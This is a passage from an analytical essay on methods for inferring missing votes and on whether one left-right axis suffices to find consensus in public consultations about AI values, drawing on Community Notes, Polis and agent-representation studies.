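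This saves votes because opinions follow patterns. The equation behind Community Notes has two numbers for each person and two for each note. For 1,000 people and 1,000 statements, the model has to learn about 4,000 numbers to predict a million votes, and 50,000 votes are plenty for that. With two viewpoint numbers for each person and statement instead of one, it has to learn about 6,000. With 20, it has to learn about 42,000, or almost one for every vote. The number of votes therefore limits how complex a model of people's opinions can be.

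In *Elicitation Inference Optimization for Multi-Principal-Agent Alignment*, Konya, Qiu and colleagues (2022) combine this kind of model with a language model that reads the statements, so that what the system learns from one conversation or language can help with another. They report that the number of votes needed from each person stays constant as the numbers of people and statements grow. If 50 votes per person are enough for 1,000 statements, the same 50 would be enough for 10,000, even though they would fill only 0.5% of the matrix. This property would be very useful for large consultations, but it depends on new statements dividing people in ways the model has already learned.

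A language model can also predict a participant's vote directly, using their earlier votes and comments. Small and other members of the Polis team tested this in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, and warned against using predictions to replace participants. Predicting votes is an older idea, known as virtual democracy. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) lists earlier systems that learned people's preferences about driverless cars, food donations and kidney exchanges, and then voted on their behalf.

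In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), models trained for the purpose predicted which of two policies a person preferred about 70–77% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. They did better than a rule that assumed everyone follows their party. Predictions this accurate are useful for deciding what to ask next, but they are a weak basis for measuring consensus. Suppose a model correctly predicts 75% of approvals and 75% of disapprovals. A statement with 90% real approval then appears to have 70%, and one with 20% appears to have 35%. Predicting more votes doesn't help, because the errors don't cancel out.

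### Whose votes the model gets wrong

In the same work, the predictions were more accurate for participants who were younger, liberal or college-educated. Uneven error rates can make groups appear to disagree when they don't. If the model is right 75% of the time about one group and 65% about another, a statement that 90% of both groups support appears to have 70% approval in the first and 62% in the second. A developer who ranks statements by their lowest approval in any group would rank this one lower because the model's predictions are less accurate for the second group.

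Inferring missing votes can also hide a real disagreement. In the small vote matrix from the first section, Chloe had the same position on the single axis as Ana and Ben, but only she rejected the statement about setting out each side's best arguments. If she had never seen that statement, a model with one axis would have predicted that she agreed with it, because people at both ends of the axis did, and its estimated approval would have been 100% instead of 80%. If Ben's vote had been missing instead, the model would have predicted it correctly.

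The model needs fewer votes because it assumes that a few numbers describe everyone, so its worst errors are about people they don't describe. A developer often needs these people's votes most, because they might reveal an objection that the main divide doesn't capture. A final round of real votes on the finalists would reveal Chloe's objection, but not if the software had already used inferred votes to discard the statement she would have preferred.

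Halpern and colleagues considered filling in the matrix and then choosing statements from it, but thought this was unlikely to allow the kind of worst-case guarantee they prove for their own method. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), which uses Remesh data, tries to check how inferred votes affect its results. It repeats its comparison of selection methods on data from the Habermas Machine study, in which every participant rated every statement they were asked to. But the public version of that data doesn't include participants' political leanings, so the check had to leave out the paper's bridging method and its measure of consensus. It therefore can't show how inferred votes affect a search for bridging statements.

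### Giving some raters more weight

Another way to save votes is to learn more from the people whose votes carry the most information. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, add one number per rater to the Community Notes equation:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u·i_n + f_u·f_n

The new number, ρ_u, measures how strongly a rater's judgements follow a note's estimated quality, after accounting for the rater's leniency and viewpoint. The standard system sets it to 1 for everyone. If someone rates at random or purely by political side, their ρ_u falls, and so does their influence on the note's intercept.

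The team fitted the model to about 45 million ratings of notes on political posts from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. The differences in weight were mostly modest. The median rater counted about as much as before, while those at the first percentile counted about half as much. The new system needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the standard one. The reduction was 24–27% with two viewpoint numbers per rater instead of one.

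Nobody knows a note's true quality, so the team measured accuracy by comparing each system's early estimate with its later estimate, after more ratings had come in. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a system that quickly settled on the wrong answer would do well on this test, so they also generated artificial ratings with known qualities. When 30% of the artificial raters were bad, the new method reduced the error from 0.194 to 0.143. With no bad raters, the error fell only from 0.107 to 0.101. These results support the method, though the artificial bad raters were bad in exactly the way the new number is designed to detect.

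Little of this saving would carry over to a consultation on AI values. The first obstacle is practical, since a rater's sensitivity to quality is hard to estimate from few ratings. When the team split each rater's history in two and estimated sensitivity from each half, the correlation between the two estimates was 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50. Most people would contribute no more than that to a consultation.

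Unequal weights also face an objection of principle. Goyal and colleagues defend them by describing Community Notes as a way to gather information rather than a vote. They expect that an expert who spots a flaw before others will gain influence once later ratings prove them right. But if someone objects to a value for reasons unrelated to the main divide, the method would treat their votes as noise, and they may never be proved right because there is no fact for others to discover.

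Goyal and colleagues noticed a related problem with a simpler scheme that gives more weight to raters whose votes are easy to predict. The scheme favours extreme partisans and penalises people whose views don't fit well on a single axis, even though those people are often the most thoughtful raters.

### Interviewing a person once and sending an agent

The most extreme way to save votes is to interview someone once and let an AI agent take part for them. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. The researchers recruited 746 Americans to help divide a budget among four priorities for each AI safety topic. On privacy, for example, the priorities included personal ownership of data and limits on government surveillance.

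Each participant went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic. In one, an agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf in a discussion with other agents. In another, they joined the discussion themselves. In another, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and four invented ones.

On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, representation by an agent 6.9, and the single AI system 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that agents recovered 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The difference in fairness between agents and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

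The 68% comes from a questionnaire participants filled in after each process. By the same calculation, agents recovered about 58% of the gap when participants compared the processes directly, and 40% in the ratings they gave along the way. More importantly, "direct discussion" meant talking to four AI agents, so the study never compared agents with a conversation among people. Participants split evenly when asked which of these two they would prefer.

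Satisfaction also doesn't show that the agents reached the budget the people would have reached. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, but some felt theirs had given in too easily, and one complained that their agent had been "steamrolled". People also changed their own preferred budgets slightly less when an agent spoke for them (13.9 percentage points on average) than in direct discussion (15.4). If deliberation is partly meant to let people reconsider, they lose some of that benefit by sending an agent.

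### How an agent's instructions affect its influence

In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions among agents that represented simulated people, or personas. They measured a persona's influence by how similar its preferred budget was to the group's final one:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If a persona wanted to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group chose 25/25/25/25, the differences add up to 40, and the similarity is 80.

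Personas had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, to cooperate less, or to ask for specific numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the other four models. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no significant difference.

Every vote on Polis counts the same, but an agent's influence can depend on how well its owner writes instructions or which model the owner can afford. Organisers could reduce these differences by giving every agent the same model and a word limit. In the study with real participants, 80% were at least moderately worried that someone could manipulate such a system.

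Anthis and colleagues turned to budgets because their first design produced agreement too easily. In 1,000 earlier discussions, agents had drafted policies in ordinary language for governing swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended as early as possible because the agents already agreed, and the personas were easily satisfied with the results. People can write a policy that offers more of everything, but they have to give something up when they divide a budget. Human participants could also agree too easily, so a developer that finds wide support for a set of principles should then ask people to rank them or divide a fixed number of points among them.

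The personas' quick agreement may also come from the language models themselves. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where agents interview their users, remember what they learn, and can then join deliberations without asking them again. On a measure of textual similarity where identical texts score 1, opinions within the same deliberation averaged 0.745 when agents wrote them from memory and 0.649 when they followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words.

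The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, and the people who agreed to those interviews may have been unusual. But longer stored profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive, which suggests that the agents used the model's default view where they lacked information about their users. Interviewing people again on each topic seems to help, but it takes time that the agents were supposed to save.

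## What is lost when opinions are placed on a single axis?

Methods that fill in missing votes describe each person with a few numbers, or in the simplest case just one, as Community Notes does. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) reports that X has added models to the system since its launch, some for particular topics or groups of users, but that each still represents a viewpoint with a single number. A consultation that sorts people only into left and right keeps even less information, because everyone on the same side gets the same position.

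Polis can also reduce opinions to one axis, though this is less obvious because its map has two dimensions. Its consensus score uses only the opinion groups, so if the software finds two groups, as it did in the UberX consultation and in Anthropic's project, the score accounts for only the divide between them.

### The best single axis

The first step in finding the axis that best fits the votes is to subtract the average vote on each statement from every vote in the matrix on that statement. This centring removes each statement's overall popularity and leaves the differences between people. A one-dimensional embedding then gives participant i a number u_i and statement j a number v_j, and predicts the centred vote as u_i × v_j. A table of such products has rank one, and the best rank-one approximation is the one with the smallest total squared error.

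A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, finds it. It splits any table into a sum of rank-one tables and gives each a singular value, σ, which measures its size. Keeping only the largest gives the best single axis, and the rest determine what is missing:

squared error = σ_2² + σ_3² + …

share kept = σ_1² / (σ_1² + σ_2² + σ_3² + …)

The discarded singular values measure how much of the variation in people's votes the axis leaves out. They don't show whose votes that variation came from, or whether it was real disagreement or noise.

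We can try this on the first three statements in Ana's table, which all five people voted on. The squared singular values are 10.32 and 2.48 (the third is zero), so one axis keeps 81% of the variation. But if we use that axis to reconstruct Chloe's vote on setting out each side's best arguments, we get +0.13, a faint agreement, when she voted −1. This one vote accounts for about half of the total squared error.

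Community Notes uses a variant of this approximation. It centres the ratings with intercepts, fits only the ratings it has, and penalises large parameter values. It still represents viewpoints with a rank-one table, so it has the same limitation.

### False consensus and missed consensus

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a consultation, half on the left and half on the right. In each half, 80% trust institutions such as health agencies and courts, and 20% don't.

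| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Trust institutions | 400 | 400 |
| Distrust institutions | 100 | 100 |

One statement is that the assistant should treat official health advice as correct. Everyone who trusts institutions approves of it, and everyone else rejects it. Because 80% of the left and 80% of the right approve, it looks like an excellent bridging consensus. If we group the same votes by trust in institutions instead, approval is 100% in one group and 0% in the other, so Remesh's lowest-approval score falls from 0.80 to 0.

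The 80% figures are correct, but they don't show whether the same people object each time. Suppose the developer adopts ten statements, each with 80% approval in both parties. If different people object to each one, a typical participant dislikes about two of the ten rules. If the same people always object, 200 participants dislike all ten rules and the other 800 dislike none. Approval by party is identical in the two cases, so a developer who looks only at party won't know when a fifth of participants object to every rule and need an answer.

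The single axis also misdescribes statements that only the distrusters like. These get 20% support on both the left and the right, so the model gives them a neutral viewpoint and a low intercept, as it would a badly written statement that most people disliked. Andreou and Sirivianos found this pattern when they refitted the Community Notes model with one axis and with two. In the one-axis version, notes with support at one end of the second axis appeared weakly polarised and less helpful.

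A single axis can also hide agreement between people who differ in other ways. Suppose all 500 people on the left approve of a statement that the assistant should volunteer criticism of large companies, and everyone on the right rejects it. On a left-right axis, this is one-sided support. But 400 of the supporters trust institutions and 100 don't, and those two groups may disagree bitterly about much else. Andreou and Sirivianos argue that when two people share a political position but differ in their trust of institutions, they bridge a real disagreement by endorsing the same note, which a model that puts them at the same point doesn't register.

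This missed consensus seems less serious than the false one for an assistant that serves the whole public, because half the participants still reject the statement. It matters more for an assistant with a narrower audience. For example, a trade union choosing values for its own assistant might have few members on the right but a deep split over trust, and it would want to know which statements both sides of that split accept.

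No single rule corrects both errors. Andreou and Sirivianos point out that requiring agreement across both axes is stricter than the present rule, while requiring it across either one is more permissive. The strict rule would reject both the statement about health advice and the one about companies. The permissive rule would accept the health statement, since it has equal support from left and right, and could also accept the one about companies if 50% support from both trusters and distrusters were enough. The strict rule better fits the claim that every camp accepts a statement.

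A developer would also have to change how the system chooses winners. A second number per person records who supports a note, but it doesn't affect which notes are selected unless the selection rule uses it. Community Notes selects notes by their intercept, and in the refitted models, notes that divided people along the second axis had low intercepts whether the model used one axis or two.

### Three people with no common ground

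The consensus region is the set of positions that everyone accepts. To see how it depends on the number of dimensions, suppose each person has an ideal position and accepts any position within a certain distance of it.

On a line, each person's acceptable range is an interval. If every two intervals overlap, all of them share at least one point. This is because the interval that starts furthest to the right overlaps the one that ends furthest to the left, and every other interval contains that overlap, since it starts no later and ends no earlier. This is the one-dimensional case of Helly's theorem in geometry. It would make a developer's work much easier, because if every two people could find something acceptable to both, there would be something acceptable to all.

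When opinions vary along two axes, every pair of people may be able to agree even though the whole group cannot. Suppose three people are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and each accepts any position within 1.1 of their own. Any two of them can agree on the midpoint between them, which is 1 away from each. But no position is acceptable to all three, because even the closest candidate, the centre of the triangle, is about 1.155 from every corner.

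Projecting the triangle onto one of its sides puts the three people at 0, 1 and 2. They accept the ranges from −1.1 to 1.1, from −0.1 to 2.1 and from 0.9 to 3.1. All three ranges include everything from 0.9 to 1.1, so the axis shows a consensus region that doesn't exist in two dimensions.

If a developer acted on this result and chose a position at 1 on the axis, someone would still have to decide where it stood on the dimension that the axis leaves out. If we measure that dimension as height above the side we projected onto, the two people at the ends of that side accept the position only if its height is 0.46 or less, and the third accepts it only if its height is at least 0.63.

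The triangle is an unfavourable case for one axis. The three people differ equally in both directions, so the two singular values are equal and even the best axis keeps only half the variation. For any set of opinions, though, the error has the same direction, because projecting points onto a line can bring them closer together but never moves them further apart. If each person's tolerance stays the same, a position that suits everyone in the plane still suits everyone when projected onto the line. Reducing opinions to one axis can therefore create an apparent consensus region or enlarge a real one, but it can't hide one. Missed consensus results instead from the rule that support counts as bridging only if it comes from both ends of the axis.

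Votes can sometimes expose the problem. If there is a statement at the midpoint of each side of the triangle, each statement is within reach of two people and 1.73 away from the third.

| | Statement between A and B | Statement between B and C | Statement between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | agree | disagree | agree |
| Person B | agree | agree | disagree |
| Person C | disagree | agree | agree |

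In this table, each person rejects the statement that the other two accept. *On the Complexity of Opinions and Online Discussions* (Upadhyay, De and colleagues, 2018) proves that no single axis can reproduce this pattern if everyone has the same tolerance. On a line, one of the three people must be between the other two. Any statement close enough for both outer people to accept is also close enough for the middle person to accept, but in the table the middle person rejects it.

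Upadhyay and colleagues also consider a voting rule in which people agree with every statement on their side of zero. One axis is even more restrictive under this rule, because any two people must either vote the same way on every statement or vote opposite ways on every statement. Community Notes avoids this only because its intercepts allow for notes that everyone likes.

When opinions vary along two dimensions, Helly's theorem guarantees a point acceptable to everybody only if every three acceptable areas share a point. With five dimensions, every six must share one. So common ground between each pair of groups is encouraging, but it doesn't show that there is a rule all the groups would accept.

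The theorem also assumes that anyone who accepts two positions accepts every position between them, which may be false even on a single axis. Someone might accept an assistant that always gives its political opinions and one that never does, but not one that gives them half the time.

Majority voting has a similar weakness. If everyone stands on a line and prefers whatever is nearer, the median voter's position can't lose a majority vote to any alternative. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) stress in *Polarization and Ideology* that this result is fragile, because even a tiny departure from a pure line removes the median. In the triangle, the midpoint of any side beats the centre by two votes to one, but a position slightly closer to the third person and to one of the other two beats the midpoint. The Habermas Machine therefore needs a way to choose a winner when its simulated elections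 produce a cycle in which every option loses to another.

### The case for one axis

These examples assume that we know everyone's position. A real platform has to estimate positions from a few votes per person, so extra dimensions may only fit noise. That is why Wojcik and colleagues gave Community Notes a single axis, and X still cites the same reason, according to Andreou and Sirivianos.

A single axis is also easier to explain, since anyone can understand that a statement has support from both ends. With two axes, rotating both together leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so the model doesn't determine which direction is "left-right" and which is "trust". If a rule requires support from both sides of each axis, the rotation chosen can change which statements pass. Extra axes also multiply the number of groups. Splitting people in two on each of five axes gives 32 groups, some of which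 would contain only a handful of participants, and a rule that gave every group a veto might approve nothing.

The best evidence for one axis comes from *The Structure of Political Choices* (Marble and Tyler, 2021), which tested models of political opinion on answers from American politicians and the public that were not used to fit the models. Models with several dimensions predicted these answers no better than a model with one. Some were so overfitted that they did worse than a model that left out people's positions.

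Marble and Tyler distinguish the number of dimensions from what political scientists call constraint, which is how well a person's views on some issues predict their views on others. In their model, the chance that person i says yes to question j rises with

α_j + β_j·γ_i

where α_j reflects the question's overall popularity, γ_i is the person's position, and β_j is how strongly the answer depends on that position. The number of dimensions is the length of the list γ_i. Constraint is how much better the predictions are with γ_i than without it. They found that one dimension was enough for both populations but that constraint was much lower among the public, whose answers depended mostly on idiosyncratic reasons. Their example is a fiscal conservative who favours generous unemployment benefits, perhaps after having been unemployed.

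The worry about false consensus is weaker if most dissent is idiosyncratic. The 20% who reject one popular statement would then be mostly different people from the 20% who reject the next, so there would be no consistent minority for a second axis to represent. But if people's opinions on one question do little to predict their opinions on another, the case for relying on the left-right axis is also weaker, because left and right may not have been opposed on many questions in the first place.

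An average of prediction errors can also miss a false consensus. Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants reject the same three statements out of 100, and one axis describes all the other votes perfectly. Predicting that everyone agrees with those three statements would be wrong for 600 of the 100,000 votes, or 0.6%. A second axis would barely improve overall accuracy, and a test of that accuracy might even favour leaving it out. But if the developer turns ten statements into rules, including those three, the 200 people will have rejected three of the ten rules.

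### Why polarised votes look one-dimensional

A single axis predicts votes in legislatures well, which its defenders can also cite in its favor. Aldrich and colleagues quote an estimate that preferences along one dimension account for about three quarters of the votes cast by members of the US Congress. But they also give a reason not to infer from this that the members' preferences are one-dimensional.

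They ran 3,600 simulations of legislatures in which they knew the true number of dimensions. Each legislature had 101 members in two parties, with random positions on one to 20 independent issues. In some simulations the parties had the same average positions, and in others their averages differed on up to four issues. The members voted on 525 random proposals, and W-NOMINATE, a standard program, then estimated their positions from the votes alone.

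To measure how well a given number of axes fitted the votes, they compared the program's errors with those of a simple guess that everyone votes with the majority:

fit = (minority votes − prediction errors) / minority votes

When the parties didn't differ, one axis fitted as well as it does in the real Senate only if there were really one to three issues. When the parties were moderately far apart on a few issues, one axis fitted about that well whether there were really one, seven or 15. The parties needed to be no further apart than they were in the Senate of 1959–60, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War.

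If people's positions on each of five unrelated issues have a variance of 1, the best single axis keeps 20% of the total variance. If people then split into two equal parties whose averages are four units apart on one issue, the variance on that issue rises by 4, and the best axis keeps 5/9 of the total, or 56%. At six units apart, it keeps 71%. Members of the same party still differ from one another as much as before on all five issues, but those differences are now a smaller share of the total.

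If this is what happens, analysing each party separately should reveal the hidden dimensions, and in the simulations it did. Aldrich and colleagues then applied the same method to Senate votes from 1945 to 2010. Over the last few decades of that period, votes in the whole chamber looked increasingly one-dimensional, but votes within each party did not. They conclude that the parties have moved apart, and that senators may disagree about at least as many things as before.

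The evidence has limits, which Aldrich and colleagues largely acknowledge. One or two dimensions still predict most votes, and a good summary of the data is valuable even if it isn't a true picture of what people think. If party determined most of a senator's votes and the rest were random, the noise would look like extra dimensions in an analysis within each party. Aldrich and colleagues also measure fit on the same votes that the program learned from, whereas Marble and Tyler's test would have penalised a model for learning noise. The simulations therefore show that an axis can fit well while hiding many disagreements, but they don't establish that those disagreements exist.

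The meaning of the axis can also change. Civil rights and abortion were once largely separate from the main divide in Congress and later became part of it. Aldrich and colleagues suggest that this may have happened because the parties changed their positions, not because the underlying connection between the issues changed. If this happened with AI policy, a statement could lose its bridging status because parties took sides on it, even if people's reasons for supporting it had not changed.

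A consultation on AI values also covers a much narrower range of issues than a legislature does. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* reports that voting that looks one-dimensional across an entire Congress is usually multidimensional on individual major bills and policy areas. Knowing whether people are on the left or right may help predict their views on taxes, guns and immigration, but be of little help in predicting whether they want a chatbot to defer to doctors.

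A developer can check for a united minority without fitting a second axis. If everyone votes on the finalists and 20% reject each of two statements, about 4% of participants should reject both if their reasons are unrelated, compared with 20% if the same people object each time. Approval rates on the left and right would be the same in either case. Some of the people who reject both may reject most statements, so the developer should also look at how they voted on other statements and read what they wrote.

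## How many dimensions does real voting data need?

Counting how many people reject the same two statements can reveal a united minority when there are only a few finalist statements. To find out whether a whole vote matrix needs a second axis, an analyst has to fit it with different numbers of axes and compare how well each version predicts votes left out of the fit. Andreou and Sirivianos did this for Community Notes, refitting the system's basic model to 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million people on 2.33 million notes. Wojcik and colleagues chose a single axis in 2022, when they had about 7,000 notes and worried that extra axes would only fit noise. That is much less of a concern with 300 times as many notes.

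### Predicting ratings outside the fit

Andreou and Sirivianos kept X's equation and its penalties, but gave each rater and each note zero, one, two or three viewpoint numbers. With zero, the model uses only each rater's leniency and each note's general appeal. They fitted the model to 98% of the ratings and used it to predict the other 2%. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful", and the error is the root-mean-square difference between the predicted and actual ratings.

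| Viewpoint numbers | Error | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3771 | |
| 1 | 0.3085 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.3% |

These four errors come from 55.7 million ratings that X released in July 2026. X keeps only its newest release online, and it replaced the larger June file before the team had tested three axes on it. On the June data, the errors with zero, one and two axes were 0.3759, 0.2936 and 0.2784, so the second axis reduced the error there too. On the July data, it did so in each of five random choices of which ratings to set aside.

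The second axis therefore improves predictions about a quarter as much as the first, and the third adds almost nothing. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether the third axis reflects a weak but real disagreement or just noise.

### Why the share of variation proves nothing

Many studies instead report how much of the variation in the votes each axis accounts for. By that measure, the second axis of Community Notes looks almost as important as the first, since it accounts for 43% of the variation in the notes' fitted positions and the first accounts for 57%.

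To check this measure, Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the rating values at random while keeping which notes each rater had rated. This removed any trace of the raters' opinions, yet the two axes split the variation 50% to 50%. Noise varies equally in every direction, so axes fitted to it come out about equally long. Similarly, three axes fitted to the real July data split the variation 36%, 33% and 31%, which looks like three equally important disagreements, even though the third axis barely improves the predictions. The test on set-aside ratings does not have this flaw. On the scrambled data, a model with two axes predicted slightly worse than one with none.

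This weakens some evidence from other studies. In the PARETO study, the second axis captured almost as much variation as the first, but nobody can tell how much of the second axis is noise until someone tries to predict answers that weren't used in the fit. The UberX consultation has the same problem. Its map left out more than 70% of the variance, which presumably came partly from real disagreement and partly from careless clicking.

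### Whether the axis describes people or topics

A second axis could improve predictions without representing a second kind of viewpoint. It might only separate notes about COVID from other notes, or contested notes from uncontested ones. Andreou and Sirivianos tested these possibilities in four steps.

1. They removed all ratings of notes on COVID and vaccines and on Ukraine and Russia, the two topics furthest out on the second axis.
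2. They estimated each rater's position on two axes from 45.9 million ratings of notes on eight other topics, including guns, climate and scams.
3. They froze those positions and used half of the ratings of the COVID notes to place each note.
4. They predicted the other half, and then did the same for Ukraine.

| Error on | No axes | One axis | Two axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
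| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

On both topics, the second axis cut the remaining error by about a fifth, and it helped more than the first. The gain vanished when the team shuffled the second-axis positions among the raters. So people's ratings of notes about guns and scams help predict their ratings of notes about vaccines, beyond what their first-axis positions predict. A topic label could not produce this result, because the model had learned the raters' positions without any notes on the topic. A general measure of how contested a note is could not produce it either, because the model has to predict which raters will like the note.

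A second axis reduces the error by 6% overall, but by about 20% on the two topics where one would most expect it to matter. This is the best evidence in the study that people differ in at least two ways. It also shows how much an average over all topics can hide.

### What the second axis might be

Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis as left-right politics and the second as trust in institutions, based on where the topics fall. Notes on immigration divide raters the most on the first axis but are near zero on the second. Notes on COVID and Ukraine are furthest from zero on the second, and people argue about whether to believe official sources on both topics, as well as about politics.

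The name is plausible, but nobody asked the raters whether they trust institutions. The team also cites authors' tendency to write notes that match their own position on the second axis (a correlation of 0.36). That would be true of almost any lasting difference between people, so it is weak evidence that this one is trust. The transfer test shows that a second difference between people carries over from topic to topic, but that difference may not be the one the team named. The second axis the test recovered correlated only weakly with the one in the main analysis, and just as strongly with the first axis (0.26 in both cases, ignoring the sign).

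Some of the second axis could simply reflect raters' leniency that the intercepts fail to absorb, and some could come from a curve in the first axis. If moderates like notes that both extremes dislike, the model needs a second number to represent this, even though every rater can still be placed on one line. Among active raters, these two explanations together account for less than 10% of the variation in second-axis positions. X's groupings of raters by region, country or language account for about 7%.

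Geography could also affect how the system's single axis relates to politics. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the two in 13 countries. X doesn't reveal who its raters are, so they looked at the accounts whose posts attracted notes. They placed each account on a left-right scale and an anti-elite scale, using the members of parliament it followed and an expert survey of parties. They measured how well each scale predicted whether the notes on an account's posts would fall above or below zero on the system's axis. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

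In France, the left-right scale scored 0.79 and the anti-elite scale 0.59. In Argentina, the anti-elite scale scored higher, at 0.86 compared with 0.68 for left-right. Both scored 0.82 in the United States, probably because two parties are too few to tell the scales apart. This is unfortunate because *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) reports that the United States is where an anti-establishment dimension is most clearly important.

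Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that Community Notes finds the main political divide in every country they studied. This is a useful check on what the axis means, but they did not test whether one axis is enough. Because Community Notes fits all its raters together, their results suggest that the combined data could need two axes even if each country needs only one. This would happen if, for example, French raters divided by left and right and Argentine raters by attitudes to elites. X's regional groupings explain only a small share of the variation, but that doesn't rule this out, because raters in both countries could be spread widely around the same average. Fitting each country separately would test this.

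Some places probably need two dimensions. *Far-right party influence on polarization dynamics in electoral campaign* (2024) analysed retweets during Spanish elections and found that the left-right divide dominated in Andalusia, while in Barcelona a divide over independence cut across it. Pro-independence parties of the radical left and centre-right ended up close together there. Retweets measure whom people choose to amplify, which is only loosely related to how they would vote on a statement.

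Whatever the second axis represents, raters with at least 50 ratings spread out continuously along it, whereas they fall into two camps on the first. This is a problem for a developer who wants each opinion group to accept a rule, because there is no natural point at which to separate trusting raters from distrusting ones. A statement's lowest approval across groups would depend on where the developer drew the line.

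### Which notes fail to get published

Andreou and Sirivianos took the 20% of notes that divided raters least on the first axis and sorted them by their distance from zero on the second. Among notes with at least 100 ratings, X had published 71.5% of those nearest zero on the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it. With no minimum, the shares were 45.8% and 2.7%, but that comparison is less fair because notes further from zero also received fewer ratings.

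Adding a second axis would not close this gap by itself. The notes furthest out have low intercepts whether the model has one axis or two, so X's current rule would still reject most of them. Some of them may also simply be worse notes.

These figures are somewhat reassuring about false consensus, at least on Community Notes. The system requires so much general approval that it blocks most notes that divide people on the second axis. A consultation that required only a majority of each party would let many more through. But Community Notes is less strict about the second divide than about the first. Among notes with at least 50 ratings, X published 9.5% of those that divided raters on only the second axis. It published 0.45% of those that divided raters on only the first, partly because the first divide is wider.

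### Fraud is easy and politics is hard

The share of notes that X publishes varies widely by subject. In the June data, X published about 27% of notes on scams and fraud, compared with 7.4% on elections, 6.7% on immigration and 6.3% on Israel and Gaza. The rate for all notes was just under 11%. Andreou and Sirivianos sorted the notes by keywords, which matched only a fifth of them and worked best in English, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern with their own keywords and earlier data. In the United States, X published 39% of notes about scams and 6% of those about national politics. In the weeks around the 2024 presidential election, it published 6.9% of election notes, compared with 14.7% of all notes.

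A correct note may still not appear. DiResta's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes a false rumour in 2026 that one candidate had received none of 24,000 votes. Contributors wrote fifty notes to debunk it, but none appeared. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute such failures to the system's design, because it selects for agreement rather than accuracy. They also point out that X set the heavy penalty on intercepts arbitrarily, and that changing it would change how many notes seem to have consensus behind them.

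More axes would not help with notes that already fail on the first one. Similarly, in Anthropic's consultation, the statements on the common good and on individual liberty both failed to reach consensus, and a second axis would not have created agreement between their supporters. With more axes, a developer can see why a statement failed, but still has to decide what the model should do when asked about it.

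### Surveys and comment threads

Evidence from outside Community Notes is weaker and mixed. *Charting multidimensional ideological polarization across demographic groups in the United States* (Ojer, Cárcamo and colleagues, 2025) maps 11,614 respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, based on their answers to 29 questions. The mapping method, Isomap, is designed to preserve the distances between respondents, measured along chains of people with similar answers.

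The two-dimensional map was tested for lost information by using it to predict whether someone was a Democrat or a Republican. The full set of answers predicted party with 76% accuracy, and the map's two coordinates did so with 75%. Maps with three and four dimensions did no better. But a single axis should also be good at predicting party, and the comparison did not include a one-dimensional map, so the test shows that two dimensions are enough to predict party without showing whether both are necessary.

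The direction from Black to White respondents on the map was nearly the same as the direction from Democrats to Republicans, while the direction from people without a college degree to people with one was almost at right angles to it. A developer who checked only that both parties accepted a rule could have missed a disagreement between graduates and non-graduates. But Ojer and colleagues combined surveys from 1992 to 2020, and graduates have recently moved towards the Democrats, so the angle may be wider now.

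Upadhyay and colleagues applied a stricter test to about 4,700 comment threads from Yahoo's news, finance and sports services. For each thread, they looked for the smallest number of dimensions that could reproduce every upvote and downvote. About 25% of the threads needed one dimension, 60% needed two, and 15% needed more. In one thread about Twitter's share price, people disagreed about whether the price would rise and, separately, about whether to blame the company's managers or Wall Street for the low price.

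Under this method, a thread can need two dimensions even if it has only one axis of disagreement. The voting rule has no intercept, so a thread with one popular comment and one that splits the voters already needs two. Many of the 60% may be like this, so we can't conclude that three quarters of online discussions have more than one axis of disagreement.

Requiring a perfect fit can also make the number of dimensions misleading. One careless click can add a dimension, and a thread with few votes is easy to fit whatever people think. Threads that needed one dimension had about 20 comments on average, those that needed two had about 50, and those that needed eight or more had about 2,600. For threads that need more than two or three dimensions, the method gives only an upper limit. In a test on threads known to need two, the procedure used to find that limit gave the right answer for 48% and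 was one too high for 37%.

The strongest evidence against a second axis is still Marble and Tyler's, because they also predicted answers that weren't used to fit the model and found that one dimension was enough for American policy questions. Both results could be right, since people don't have to judge a source when they answer a question about the minimum wage, but they do when they rate a note about vaccines. The Community Notes data also cover many countries.

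### Votes on how an AI should behave

None of these studies tested votes from Polis or Remesh, or votes about how an AI system should behave. A consultation on AI values could resemble either case. People seem likely to divide by trust over whether an assistant should treat official health advice as correct, but they probably don't divide along any stable line over whether it should be concise.

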